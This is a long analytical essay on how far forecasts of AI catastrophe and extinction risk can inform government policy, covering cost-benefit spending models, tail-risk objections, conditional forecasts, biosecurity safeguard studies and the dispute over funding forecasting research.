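δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything to reduce it, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values a life at $10 million, about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year, and gives no weight to future generations.

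| Assumptions | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also drew 10 million random combinations of assumptions, with risks between 0 and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of cases and zero in one-third.

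These shares are too high for the model's own assumptions. The average American consumes $56,000 a year, so giving up 15.8% of that costs her about $88,000 over ten years. In return, her risk of death falls from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones's working paper of March 2025 appears to count the cost of a ten-year programme as if it lasted one year. If we count all ten years and change nothing else, the best share in the baseline case is zero, and it rises above zero only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%.

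The correction makes the choice of forecast much more important. By Jones's method, a risk of 0.38% would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, and a risk of 3% would justify about 27%. With all ten years counted, a 0.38% risk would justify no spending, and a 3% risk would justify about 2.7% of GDP a year. This is only an illustration, because the XPT's forecasts cover the period to 2100, not one decade. Counting one future generation would lower the risk above which spending is justified from 2.4% to about 0.8%.

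The answer depends just as heavily on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, spending 0.1% of GDP for one year removes only 0.07% of the removable risk. The first spending could do far more if there are cheap, effective measures that nobody has yet funded. If it removed 5% of the removable risk, each American would pay $56 for a reduction in risk worth about $2,500, and the spending would be well worth it even at a risk well below 1%. The model's formula assumes there are no such bargains, so its answer of zero is weak evidence against modest spending. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also conclude that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks, without appealing to the interests of distant generations.

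### Taleb's objection

The cost-loss model assumes that the user knows how large the loss will be. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about extreme risks, argues that yes-or-no forecasts fail when the user doesn't know this. In Taleb (2019), *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, a trader tells his boss that the market will probably rise, and the boss is angry to discover that the trader has bet on a fall. The trader's forecast and bet are consistent because he thinks a fall is unlikely but could be enormous, so he expects the bet to be profitable on average.

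Let P(x) be the probability that a loss is greater than x, and K the threshold in a forecasting question. The expected loss from events above the threshold is

K × P(K) + ∫ₖ^∞ P(x) dx

The forecaster's answer is P(K), which gives only the first term. The second term depends on how far the loss could exceed K. For many kinds of disaster, P(x) falls in proportion to x^(−α), and a smaller α makes huge losses more common. If α is greater than 1, the sum of the two terms is α/(α − 1) times the first. If α is 1 or less, the sum is infinite unless something limits the loss. Taleb and his co-authors estimate that α is below 1 for pandemics and wars.

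Suppose forecasters correctly give a 60% chance that an AI accident will kill at least 50 people. Multiplying the probability by the threshold gives 30 expected deaths. The true expectation could be much higher, even though deaths can't exceed the world population of eight billion.

| α | Chance that an accident with at least 50 deaths has at least 5,000 | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01% | 60 |
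| 1.15 | 0.5% | 220 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 760,000 |

A perfectly accurate forecast of 60% is compatible with all three rows, but the rows call for very different precautions. Taleb and colleagues therefore describe such probabilities as "essentially useless for risk management purposes" and the research on superforecasters as a "masquerade".

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the research was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would resolve soon and whose answers had a probability of roughly 10% to 90%, not to estimate extreme losses. They want forecasters to separate real threats from false ones, and policymakers to decide how many false alarms to accept. Using illustrative figures based loosely on tournament data, they estimate that a policymaker who wants to catch 84% of real threats must react to 50% of harmless cases if she relies on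 superforecasters, and 67% if she relies on ordinary forecasters. To catch 99% of threats, she must react to 90% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 96% with ordinary forecasters. Better forecasts therefore prevent far fewer false alarms when a policymaker wants to catch almost every threat.

Tetlock and his co-authors also argue that Taleb can't avoid relying on probabilities. He accepts that some warnings are frivolous and reserves extreme precaution for a particular class of risks. But people can invent a story of catastrophe about almost any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, and somebody has to judge which stories are too improbable to act on.

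In their rejoinder, *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) ask whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. Tetlock and his co-authors had asked what a prudent American president would have done in autumn 2019 if his estimate of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. Under the cost-loss model, either change matters to anyone whose threshold it crosses. Few decisions are likely to have a threshold between 15% and 17%, but many more have one between 1% and 10%, including most of those on Richardson's list.

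Taleb's objection is strongest for AI questions with a low threshold and no practical upper limit, such as LEAP's question about an event that kills at least 50 people. It is weaker for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, because the death toll could be at most ten times the threshold. It hardly applies to extinction, since everyone alive would die, although people still disagree about how to value the generations that would never be born.

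Forecasters could answer much of the objection by giving probabilities for several thresholds, such as 50, 5,000 and 5 million deaths. Tetlock and his co-authors accept that estimating extreme losses requires forecasting the whole range of outcomes and scoring those forecasts with a rule such as the log score. But they also expect their methods of improving forecasts to help less as events become rarer, and they do not know at what point the methods stop working. The probability of 5 million deaths may matter most to the decision and be the one forecasters are least likely to get right.

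## What must an AI risk forecast contain before a government can act on it?

The cost-loss rule works with any probability, whatever its source, but a government also has to justify its decisions to the people they burden. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public. It holds that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One of its examples is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. People and companies who benefit from open models could fairly ask why they should give them up because of a speculative danger.

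Forecasters can try to persuade a sceptic by pointing to past cases, reasoning from a theory or citing their own record. Insurers, for example, use the accidents of similar drivers to price a driver's risk. For AI extinction, people have suggested the extinction of other species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't infer from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Tetlock has argued that even political events that seem unique have precedents. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, would have resembled failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties and forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but think AI extinction is much further from any precedent than such events.

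Tested theory helps people forecast asteroid impacts, but nobody has a tested theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, it wouldn't show whether people could control such a system. Without a tested theory, a government has to judge a forecast by the forecaster's record, and a good record on elections or benchmarks is little evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

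### Do explicit numbers help?

Defenders of forecasting reply that officials can't avoid probabilities by refusing to write them down. An official who calls a risk "negligible" has judged how likely it is, but nobody else can tell what probability she means. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves used a number to explain the label "techno-optimist" when they wrote that Lina Khan's 15% was about a thousand times higher than anything they would describe that way, which puts their limit at roughly 0.015%.

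Explicit numbers also expose mistakes. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. He gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid, and says that after such an attack he would put the risk of extinction from AI at one in a thousand. The chance of the attack followed by extinction is then 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times his figure for extinction from AI by any route. He might never have noticed the contradiction if he had only called the risk negligible. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the forecasters surveyed often made this mistake at first.

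Numerical forecasts can also show how a danger is changing. In the winter of 2021–22, commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The combined forecast of an invasion on Metaculus was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. An official could have learned something from the rise even if she distrusted the exact figures. But those forecasters could watch troop movements, and they learned the outcome within weeks.

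These are good reasons to publish forecasts, but they don't answer the objection about coercion. A company that loses its business because of a forecast deserves to know why the forecast is probably right, and a forecast can be coherent and regularly updated and still be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to extinction forecasts as research, and they want governments to use forecasts of milestones, such as AI's economic effects.

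Narayanan and Kapoor are less careful about their own conclusions. They write that governments should not restrict AI development, and that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader is right, because the claim is itself a forecast about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom. This is reasonable when only the restricted company's interests are at stake. It is less convincing if leaving the company alone endangers other people, who can also ask the government to justify its decision. And it hardly applies to measures that restrict nobody, such as paying for better disease surveillance.

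The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser distinguish a probability from the confidence we should have in it. They say confidence depends on how good the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasts of human extinction from AI rest on weak evidence and that reasonable opinions about the risk vary too widely.

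Suppose an engineer estimates that a rocket has a 3% chance of failing because 30 of the last 1,000 failed. A panel's median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI is also 3%, but half its members say 0.1% and half say 5.9%. If a government had to make a final decision today, it should treat the two probabilities alike. But one more launch would barely change the engineer's estimate, while resolving the panel's disagreement would either roughly double its estimate or divide it by 30. The government therefore has more reason to fund research on AI and to prefer measures it can reverse. It needs to see the range of estimates and the evidence behind them, which the median alone does not show.

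Narayanan and Kapoor doubt extinction forecasts, but they still expect AI to be important. In April 2025 they compared it with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation and set out its views in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think the pace of change in society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They want resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to become central to managing AI risk. They accept that slowing change can buy valuable time, but oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake. This position depends on forecasts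 of what AI will be able to do and which defences will work, but not on a probability of extinction.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

A government can't tell from a probability of catastrophe, even a well-supported one, how much a particular measure would reduce it. Forecasters can give two probabilities, one if the government adopts the measure and one if it doesn't, but these conditional forecasts describe what we should expect after learning what the government did, which may differ from what its action caused. The blogger Dynomight makes this point in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a criticism of the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies using betting markets.

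Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI systems will soon start causing serious accidents. If they do, the government will probably require licences for powerful systems, and otherwise it probably won't. Licences would halve the risk of catastrophe whether or not the accidents happen.

| | Probability | Chance that the government requires licences | Risk of catastrophe with licences | Risk without licences |
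|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents | 20% | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| No serious accidents | 80% | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

The correct conditional forecasts are

with licences: (0.16 × 5% + 0.08 × 0.5%)/0.24 = 3.5%

without licences: (0.04 × 10% + 0.72 × 1%)/0.76 ≈ 1.5%

A minister who took these figures as the effect of licences would conclude that they more than double the risk. They look harmful only because the government tends to require them when AI is already dangerous. To find the true effect, we have to give accidents the same 20% weight whatever the government does:

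with licences: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%

without licences: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

The accidents are a confounder because they influence both the policy and the outcome. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which Kim Jong Un's hold on power in North Korea affects both whether Hillary Clinton becomes president and whether the United States suffers a nuclear attack. In that case, a forecast of an attack "if Clinton wins" would not measure the effect of electing her.

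Forecasters can remove the confounding by giving separate estimates for a future with accidents and one without. They can also estimate the effect of adopting a policy immediately, as the teams in Karger and colleagues' Covid-19 study did. Hanson notes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that conditioning on random decisions works too. If the government chose by lottery whether to require licences, a requirement would not be a sign that accidents had already happened.

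### What would happen without the policy?

A causal forecast compares two futures, and for AI it is hard to define the one in which nobody tries to reduce the risk. For an asteroid, we can calculate the chance of a collision if nobody tries to deflect it. The United Nations' climate panel projects temperatures under several levels of greenhouse gas emissions. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable to meet customers' demand for products that follow instructions. On this view, a future with powerful AI and no work on control isn't realistic.

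Readers of the XPT's medians therefore need to know what precautions the forecasters expected. Suppose a superforecaster gives a risk of 0.38% because she expects governments to remove half of a 0.76% risk. A minister who cancelled those precautions because 0.38% sounded low would double the risk. The medians are also hard to use in Jones's spending model, which starts from the risk if nobody spends anything on prevention. The XPT did not ask for that figure.

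A government can ask forecasters to compare the risk under present law with the risk under present law plus licences, and to include the companies' own efforts in both estimates. This comparison doesn't require imagining a world without any precautions, so the reader went too far in concluding that the missing baseline makes probabilities "entirely useless" for AI risk.

### Forecasts that prove themselves wrong

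A published forecast can also change what the government does. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19, in which a government imposes social distancing if forecasters put the chance of many infections above 50%, and distancing always works. No published probability can be right, because any forecast above 50%, such as 80%, leads to distancing and few infections, while any other forecast, such as 20%, leads to no distancing and many infections.

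The problem in this example comes from the sudden change in policy at 50%. Suppose instead that AI risk would be 3% if governments did nothing, and that each percentage point in the published forecast leads them to remove two points of risk. A forecast of f then produces a risk of 3% − 2f, so the accurate forecast is the one for which

f = 3% − 2f

which gives f = 1%. But this number is easy to misread. A minister might think that a risk of 1% needs no action, when it is 1% only because governments will act.

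Conditional forecasts can avoid this. In the Covid-19 example, "many infections without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government decides. Boeken and colleagues prove that this approach is reliable only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the action named in the condition, and no confounder links that action to the outcome. Both requirements are hard to meet for AI. For example, an alarming forecast conditional only on government policy might also persuade companies to be more careful, which would change the outcome it predicts.

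Honest conditional forecasts are also hard to reward, because we see the results only of the policy the government chooses. Suppose a forecaster believes that programme A has a 50% chance of success and programme B has a 10% chance. If she reports both figures, the government will choose A, and her expected Brier score will be 0.25 (lower is better). If she instead gives A only a 5% chance, the government will choose B, and her honest 10% forecast for B will have an expected score of 0.09. Her score improves because she has steered the government to the worse programme, and nobody will find out that she misreported her view of A.

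One solution is for the government to choose partly at random and give extra weight to scores from its unlikely choices, so that the forecaster can't gain by influencing the decision. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the government must then sometimes choose a policy that looks worse. Few governments would accept this when lives are at stake. The paper instead proposes scoring forecasts of an observable stand-in for the policy's effects that doesn't depend on what the government decides.

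### Forecasts with and without safeguards

Forecasters have estimated the effect of particular safeguards against biological risks. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 strong generalist forecasters. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert answered:

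| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies must keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Major economies must also require companies that make DNA to check their customers and look for suspicious orders.

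A government can use these figures in a cost-benefit calculation. If AI gives non-experts this ability, the safeguards lower the risk by 1.25% − 0.4% = 0.85 percentage points. That would prevent at least 850 expected deaths in the year, worth at least $8.5 billion at $10 million per life. If the government thinks the chance of AI giving non-experts this ability is one in five, the safeguards are worth at least $1.7 billion. The XPT's 3% and 0.38% can't be used this way, because neither comes with an estimate of how much a safeguard would lower the risk.

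The experts were much less successful at predicting when AI would reach the abilities in the table. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A government that had planned to have its safeguards ready by 2030 would have been about five years late.

If the conditional forecasts were a good guide, the median estimate for 2028 should then have risen towards 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters after o3's result, and the median was still 0.3%. It should have been slightly higher even without AI progress, because this survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The forecasters were mostly different people, and some may have expected new safeguards. Still, the result suggests that we should be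 careful about relying on forecasters to predict how an event will change their beliefs. McCaslin and colleagues also warn that researchers don't know how accurate people's conditional forecasts are.

Parry and colleagues' survey accompanied an experiment that measured the causal effect of access to AI models. Active Site, a nonprofit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or with several AI models, some of which lacked their usual biosecurity safeguards. Random assignment prevented confounding. The forecasters predicted how many novices would complete all three tasks.

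| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only about nine people succeeded in total, so the experiment can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate. It also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. But the forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it appeared to. When 65 of them answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also gave estimates for a hypothetical future experiment in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median was 0.7%.

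AI therefore passed a demanding virology test much sooner than experts expected, but gave novices less practical help than forecasters expected. The experiment is more relevant than the test to a government deciding whether to restrict access to AI models, because it measured the effect of access.

### Which events should a government watch?

Nobody can run a randomised experiment on most routes to an AI catastrophe. McCaslin and colleagues looked instead for earlier events that would change forecasters' minds about extinction. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100 and named events that would greatly raise or lower it. The researchers turned these answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then considered a selection of these questions, estimating how likely each event was and how each answer would change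 their forecast of extinction.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by "value of information". They mean how far the answer can be expected to change a forecaster's belief, rather than how much it would improve a decision. Suppose a forecaster puts extinction at 1%. She gives a 10% chance to some event that would raise her estimate to 5%, so if it doesn't happen her estimate should fall to about 0.56%. The average change is

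0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.8 percentage points

An event that would raise her estimate to 50%, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance, would change it by only 0.1 points on average. The first event is therefore a better subject for a forecasting question, although the second would be more alarming.

For their main comparison, the researchers calculated the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that each answer would remove. These are averages for the superforecasters:

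| Question | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths and the response be ineffectual? | Interviews | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems shut many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030? | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Will developers have to disable a power-seeking AI system, at a cost of over $5 million? | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Will machines reach parity with human intelligence? | Forecasting platform | 0.14% |
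| How well will language models play chess? | Forecasting platform | 0.00% |

Among questions with answers due in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms. The study was small, and platform users don't choose questions for how informative they are about extinction. Even so, the answer to the parity question, which the researchers included because it was popular, would give these superforecasters almost no information about the danger. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that governments may be paying too much attention to AI's abilities and investment in AI, and too little to actual harm and failures of control.

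Preventing an event that warns of AI risk may not reduce the risk, because the researchers did not require the links between events to be causal. For example, if AI systems start locking people out of their bank accounts, this may be a sign that companies are giving AI too much power in general. Banning AI systems from freezing accounts would remove that warning sign but leave the danger in place. An answer can also greatly change a forecaster's belief without moving it past the point at which a government would act.

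### What AI forecasters could add

The study took a lot of work. In an early round, the superforecasters had only a minute for each question, and many of the experts who had willingly suggested events were reluctant to judge them. AI forecasters, which had probably matched skilled people on ForecastBench by July 2026, could do much of this work. They could estimate the effect of each listed event under several policies, and update the estimates whenever there was important news.

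Researchers could also use AI systems for comparisons that are difficult with people. They could describe a world with licences to one copy of a system and the same world without licences to another, then ask each for a forecast. A person who answered both questions would remember her first answer. Coherence checks are easy to automate too. Paleka and colleagues generated sets of related questions to run such checks, including questions about the space industry's revenue under different results in the American congressional elections.

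AI forecasters can also explain their numbers. *CauProphet* (2026) describes one that gives a causal argument with each probability. To forecast Chinese consumer prices, it used wholesale food prices to estimate how much a drop in grocery prices would lower the monthly index. When the official figures included a breakdown, readers could check that step as well as the final answer. Narayanan and Kapoor want this kind of explanation. However, four published forecasts are too few to show whether better explanations lead to better predictions.

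Matching human forecasters on questions that resolve within months doesn't show that an AI system can predict how a licensing law would affect the risk of extinction. A thousand copies of one system would share most of their errors, so averaging their answers would help much less than averaging a thousand people's. An AI system that has read about the XPT might just take one of its medians, 3% or 0.38%, and adjust it a little. Researchers could test for this by giving some copies false medians and seeing whether their answers changed.

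### Policies for a range of probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways agreed, but added that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. A programme to improve society's resilience costs $20 billion, saves $25 billion by reducing the damage from ordinary epidemics and cyberattacks, and removes 10% of the risk from AI. Strict limits on AI development cost $1 trillion in lost benefits and remove 60% of the risk. The table gives the total expected cost of each choice in billions of dollars.

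| Risk if the government does nothing | Do nothing | Resilience | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 4 | 1,004 |
| 0.38% | 380 | 337 | 1,152 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 2,695 | 2,200 |

The resilience programme is better than doing nothing in every row, so people who disagree about the risk can all support it. But if the risk is 3%, a government that adopts only this programme will do $495 billion worse than it would with strict limits. If the risk is 0.01%, strict limits waste about $1 trillion.

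A government that can't choose between the probabilities might pick the policy with the smallest maximum regret, which is the largest amount by which a policy could turn out worse than the best alternative. Resilience has a maximum regret of $495 billion, compared with $800 billion for doing nothing and $1 trillion for strict limits. If the government also considered a risk above about 4%, strict limits would have the smallest maximum regret instead. Robust policies therefore reduce the need for precise forecasts, but someone still has to decide which forecasts are too extreme to include.

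The government could also start with resilience and prepare strict limits to impose if certain warning signs appear. This costs less than imposing the limits now, and the public could examine the warning signs in advance. The virology result supports tying such limits to events instead of dates, since a plan based on the experts' expected date would have started far too late. The approach fails if the catastrophe comes without a warning sign, or too soon after one for the limits to work.

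The median forecast of 0.4% in the biological-risk study assumed both checks on DNA orders and a rule that keeps advanced models proprietary. The checks can stop a dangerous purchase whether or not the buyer used AI, so they would be useful even if AI added little to the risk. The rule is more controversial and would be harder to defend in that case, because people would lose open models and gain little safety. A government that wanted only the DNA checks would need a new forecast.

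## Have AI forecasts changed decisions for the better?

Even when a government commissions the forecast it needs, that forecast has practical value only if an official reads it, changes her mind because of it, decides differently as a result, and ends up better off than she would have otherwise. Defenders of forecasting often treat evidence of one of these steps as proof of the next.

| Step | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that would not |
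|---|---|---|
| An official reads the forecast | A record that she saw it before deciding | A citation in a report she may not have opened |
| Her belief changes | Her own estimate before and after | Her remark that the forecast was interesting |
| Her decision changes | Her plan beforehand, and what she then did | A decision that happens to agree with the forecast |
| The decision turns out better | Results of many decisions with and without forecasts | One decision that went well |

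Suppose officials read 40 of an institute's 100 forecasts, change their minds after 12, and change a decision after four. Three of those decisions change for the better, but the fourth change does more harm than the other three do good. The institute could truthfully report that officials read 40 forecasts or changed four decisions, and readers could not tell from either figure that the overall effect was harmful.

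A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast improved a decision, because luck also affects outcomes. An airline dispatcher may be right to load spare fuel for a 10% chance of fog, even though it will go unused nine times in ten. Counting only visible changes also misses cases where a forecast prevented a bad decision. If a minister drops a plan for a harmful rule because of a forecast, there is no new policy to point to.

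### The dispute over funding

In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year, urged effective altruists to stop funding forecasting. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it, and argued that nobody could name a decision that was demonstrably better as a result. He wrote that animal charities can count the hens that no longer live in cages, and that a charity that distributes malaria nets can cite about 200,000 lives saved. He accepted that a funder may sensibly make speculative grants that mostly fail, but only if it stops when they don't produce big successes.

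The comparison with malaria nets sets a high standard for forecasting. Analysts estimate the lives that nets save from the number of nets and from trials that compared people with and without nets. Forecasting has no equivalent trials, so its defenders have to rely on individual cases.

Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied with several.

| Example | What is public | How far the public evidence goes |
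|---|---|---|
| AI companies' rules about which safeguards more capable models need | The institute's statement that it affected important decisions | A claim of changed decisions, without details |
| Presentations to the US Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's science ministry | The institute's statement that it gave them | Officials heard the forecasts |
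| ForecastBench, the benchmark of AI forecasting | The institute's statement that senior US national security officials took an interest | Officials read the results |
| Citations in the International AI Safety Report and in newspapers | The citations | The reports' writers read the forecasts |
| A grant programme for better AI benchmarks | An announcement that cites the XPT | The forecasts probably helped to change a decision |

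The grant programme is the best documented of these. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, invited researchers to propose new benchmarks. XPT participants had expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and had found that progress on those benchmarks explained little of the disagreement about AI's impact. Rosenberg reports hearing that these findings contributed to the decision to invite proposals.

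The participants underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, but a more accurate forecast would have made the case for new benchmarks even stronger, so the forecast may have supported a good decision despite being inaccurate. It is less clear whether Coefficient Giving would have launched the programme anyway, or whether the new benchmarks have improved anyone's choices about AI. Coefficient Giving also funds a good deal of forecasting research, which gives it a reason to find the results useful.

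Rosenberg conceded that much of the evidence is confidential and that forecasting research has had far less impact than he hoped. He also agreed with a critic that it is not enough to say a forecast informed a policy. The institute shows its case studies to its funders, who judge their value, and it sets targets for prominent citations. But citations can rise without any decision changing, and funders who have already approved a grant may judge its results less strictly than others would.

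Both men have interests at stake. Rosenberg runs an organisation that, by Abramovitch's account, has received tens of millions of dollars of the disputed money. Abramovitch's reputation rests partly on forecasting, so he had some reason to praise it. But he also works at Mechanize, an AI company, makes grants, and spends much of his free time on animal welfare, which competes with forecasting for the same donors.

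A reader of Rosenberg's reply suggested that the institute might have done harm by influencing AI companies. If superforecasters underestimate extinction risk, advice based on their forecasts could have weakened the companies' rules. The institute answered that it had mostly advised on biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and experts largely agree. This agreement is only modestly reassuring, because most participants in the institute's biological-risk study expected AI to match expert virologists years later than it did.

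Nobody in the dispute estimated the total gain from forecasting, but we can work out roughly what it would take to repay $100 million. A researcher involved in the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, was confident that organisations interested in forecasts spend over $100 billion a year between them, but she expected most of them to do nothing substantial with the forecasts. If forecasts inform 1% of $100 billion in annual spending and make that portion 1% more effective, the gain is $10 million a year, which would repay $100 million in ten years. If both figures are 0.1%, the gain is $100,000 a year and repayment takes a thousand years.

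Abramovitch distrusts arguments that multiply a small percentage by a huge sum, because people estimate small percentages badly. The researcher replied that she meant a share of actual spending, which an organisation could track, not a remote chance of success. That is a fair answer for the first percentage, but nobody has measured the second, which is how much more good the spending does.

### Percentages in a minister's office

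The executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a former senior policy adviser at the British Treasury, thinks forecasters have been working on the wrong problem. In the director's experience, senior officials often don't know which risks to examine, so forecasters give them precise probabilities for questions they never asked. People who had built AI forecasting tools, some of them in government, also told the director that their users wanted help choosing questions more than they wanted probabilities.

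The director warns that a minister's private office or a senior official will probably send back a briefing that contains a raw percentage, even a relevant one, because it looks too technical. A minister who does see the percentage may not know what to do with it. The director would therefore count a better-reasoned memo as a success, even if its final advice was the same. But such a memo would have decision value only if its reasoning improved a later decision.

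On this account, numbers help mainly by exposing disagreement. Suppose two officials both write that a company supplying the government with AI systems "could" fail, but one means 20% and the other 60%. Seeing the gap gives them a reason to talk, and they may discover that the more pessimistic official has read the company's accounts. This benefit doesn't depend on either original number being good, and it wouldn't show up in either official's Brier score.

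The XPT gives some reason for doubt, because its participants spent four months seeing where they disagreed and their forecasts ended roughly where they had started. Officials may do better if their disagreements come from knowing different facts, which are easier to share than general views about how the world works. The director also says decision-makers don't care about differences of a few percentage points. That may be true of most policy, but the gap between 3% and 0.38% is itself less than three points.

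The director also has an interest, because the Swift Centre runs workshops that help organisations use forecasts, and the director complains that funders have preferred platforms and large research reports. A founder of Cultivate Labs, which wrote the software for the British government's forecasting platform, gives a similar account but a different explanation. The founder's companies have worked with more than 150 businesses, agencies and think tanks. The founder says that clients left because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored accurate predictions about matters such as budgets and product launches, and that none left because the predictions were inaccurate. Acting on the predictions that leaders ignored would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

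The founder sells software, and so has an obvious reason to blame the customers. But if the founder is right, choosing better questions won't be enough, because forecasts on the right questions may be the least welcome.

### Forecasting inside governments

The British government launched its forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020 to improve its intelligence analysis. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies logging on each morning to forecast events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or a retreat of Arctic sea ice. INFER (2023), a forecasting programme that supported the US government, reported that 2,000 people were involved.

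In October 2020, forecasts by the platform's users suggested that the risk of jihadist activity in Mozambique was greater than officials had thought. This led analysts to look at the country more closely, and later events proved the forecasters right, so the extra attention was justified. The case also supports the Swift Centre director's view that officials need help finding neglected questions. It doesn't show whether Britain then did anything different about Mozambique.

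Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, considered Cosmic Bazaar a success. It wrote that earlier American attempts to establish crowd forecasting had failed "for bureaucratic reasons", which fits the Cultivate Labs founder's account better than the director's. American intelligence officials were about to try again. In February 2023 INFER and Cosmic Bazaar announced that they would compare forecasts on the same science and technology questions.

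The British government has since closed its internal market, and the director says that American intelligence has ended its own. Neither closure is strong evidence that the forecasts were useless, because an agency may drop a useful tool when its champion moves to another job. There seems to be no published study of why the British market closed. A good study would compare the questions on the platform with the decisions officials faced at the time. If officials rarely opened the forecasts, the questions may have been the problem. The founder's explanation would be more convincing if officials read the forecasts and disregarded mainly the unwelcome ones.

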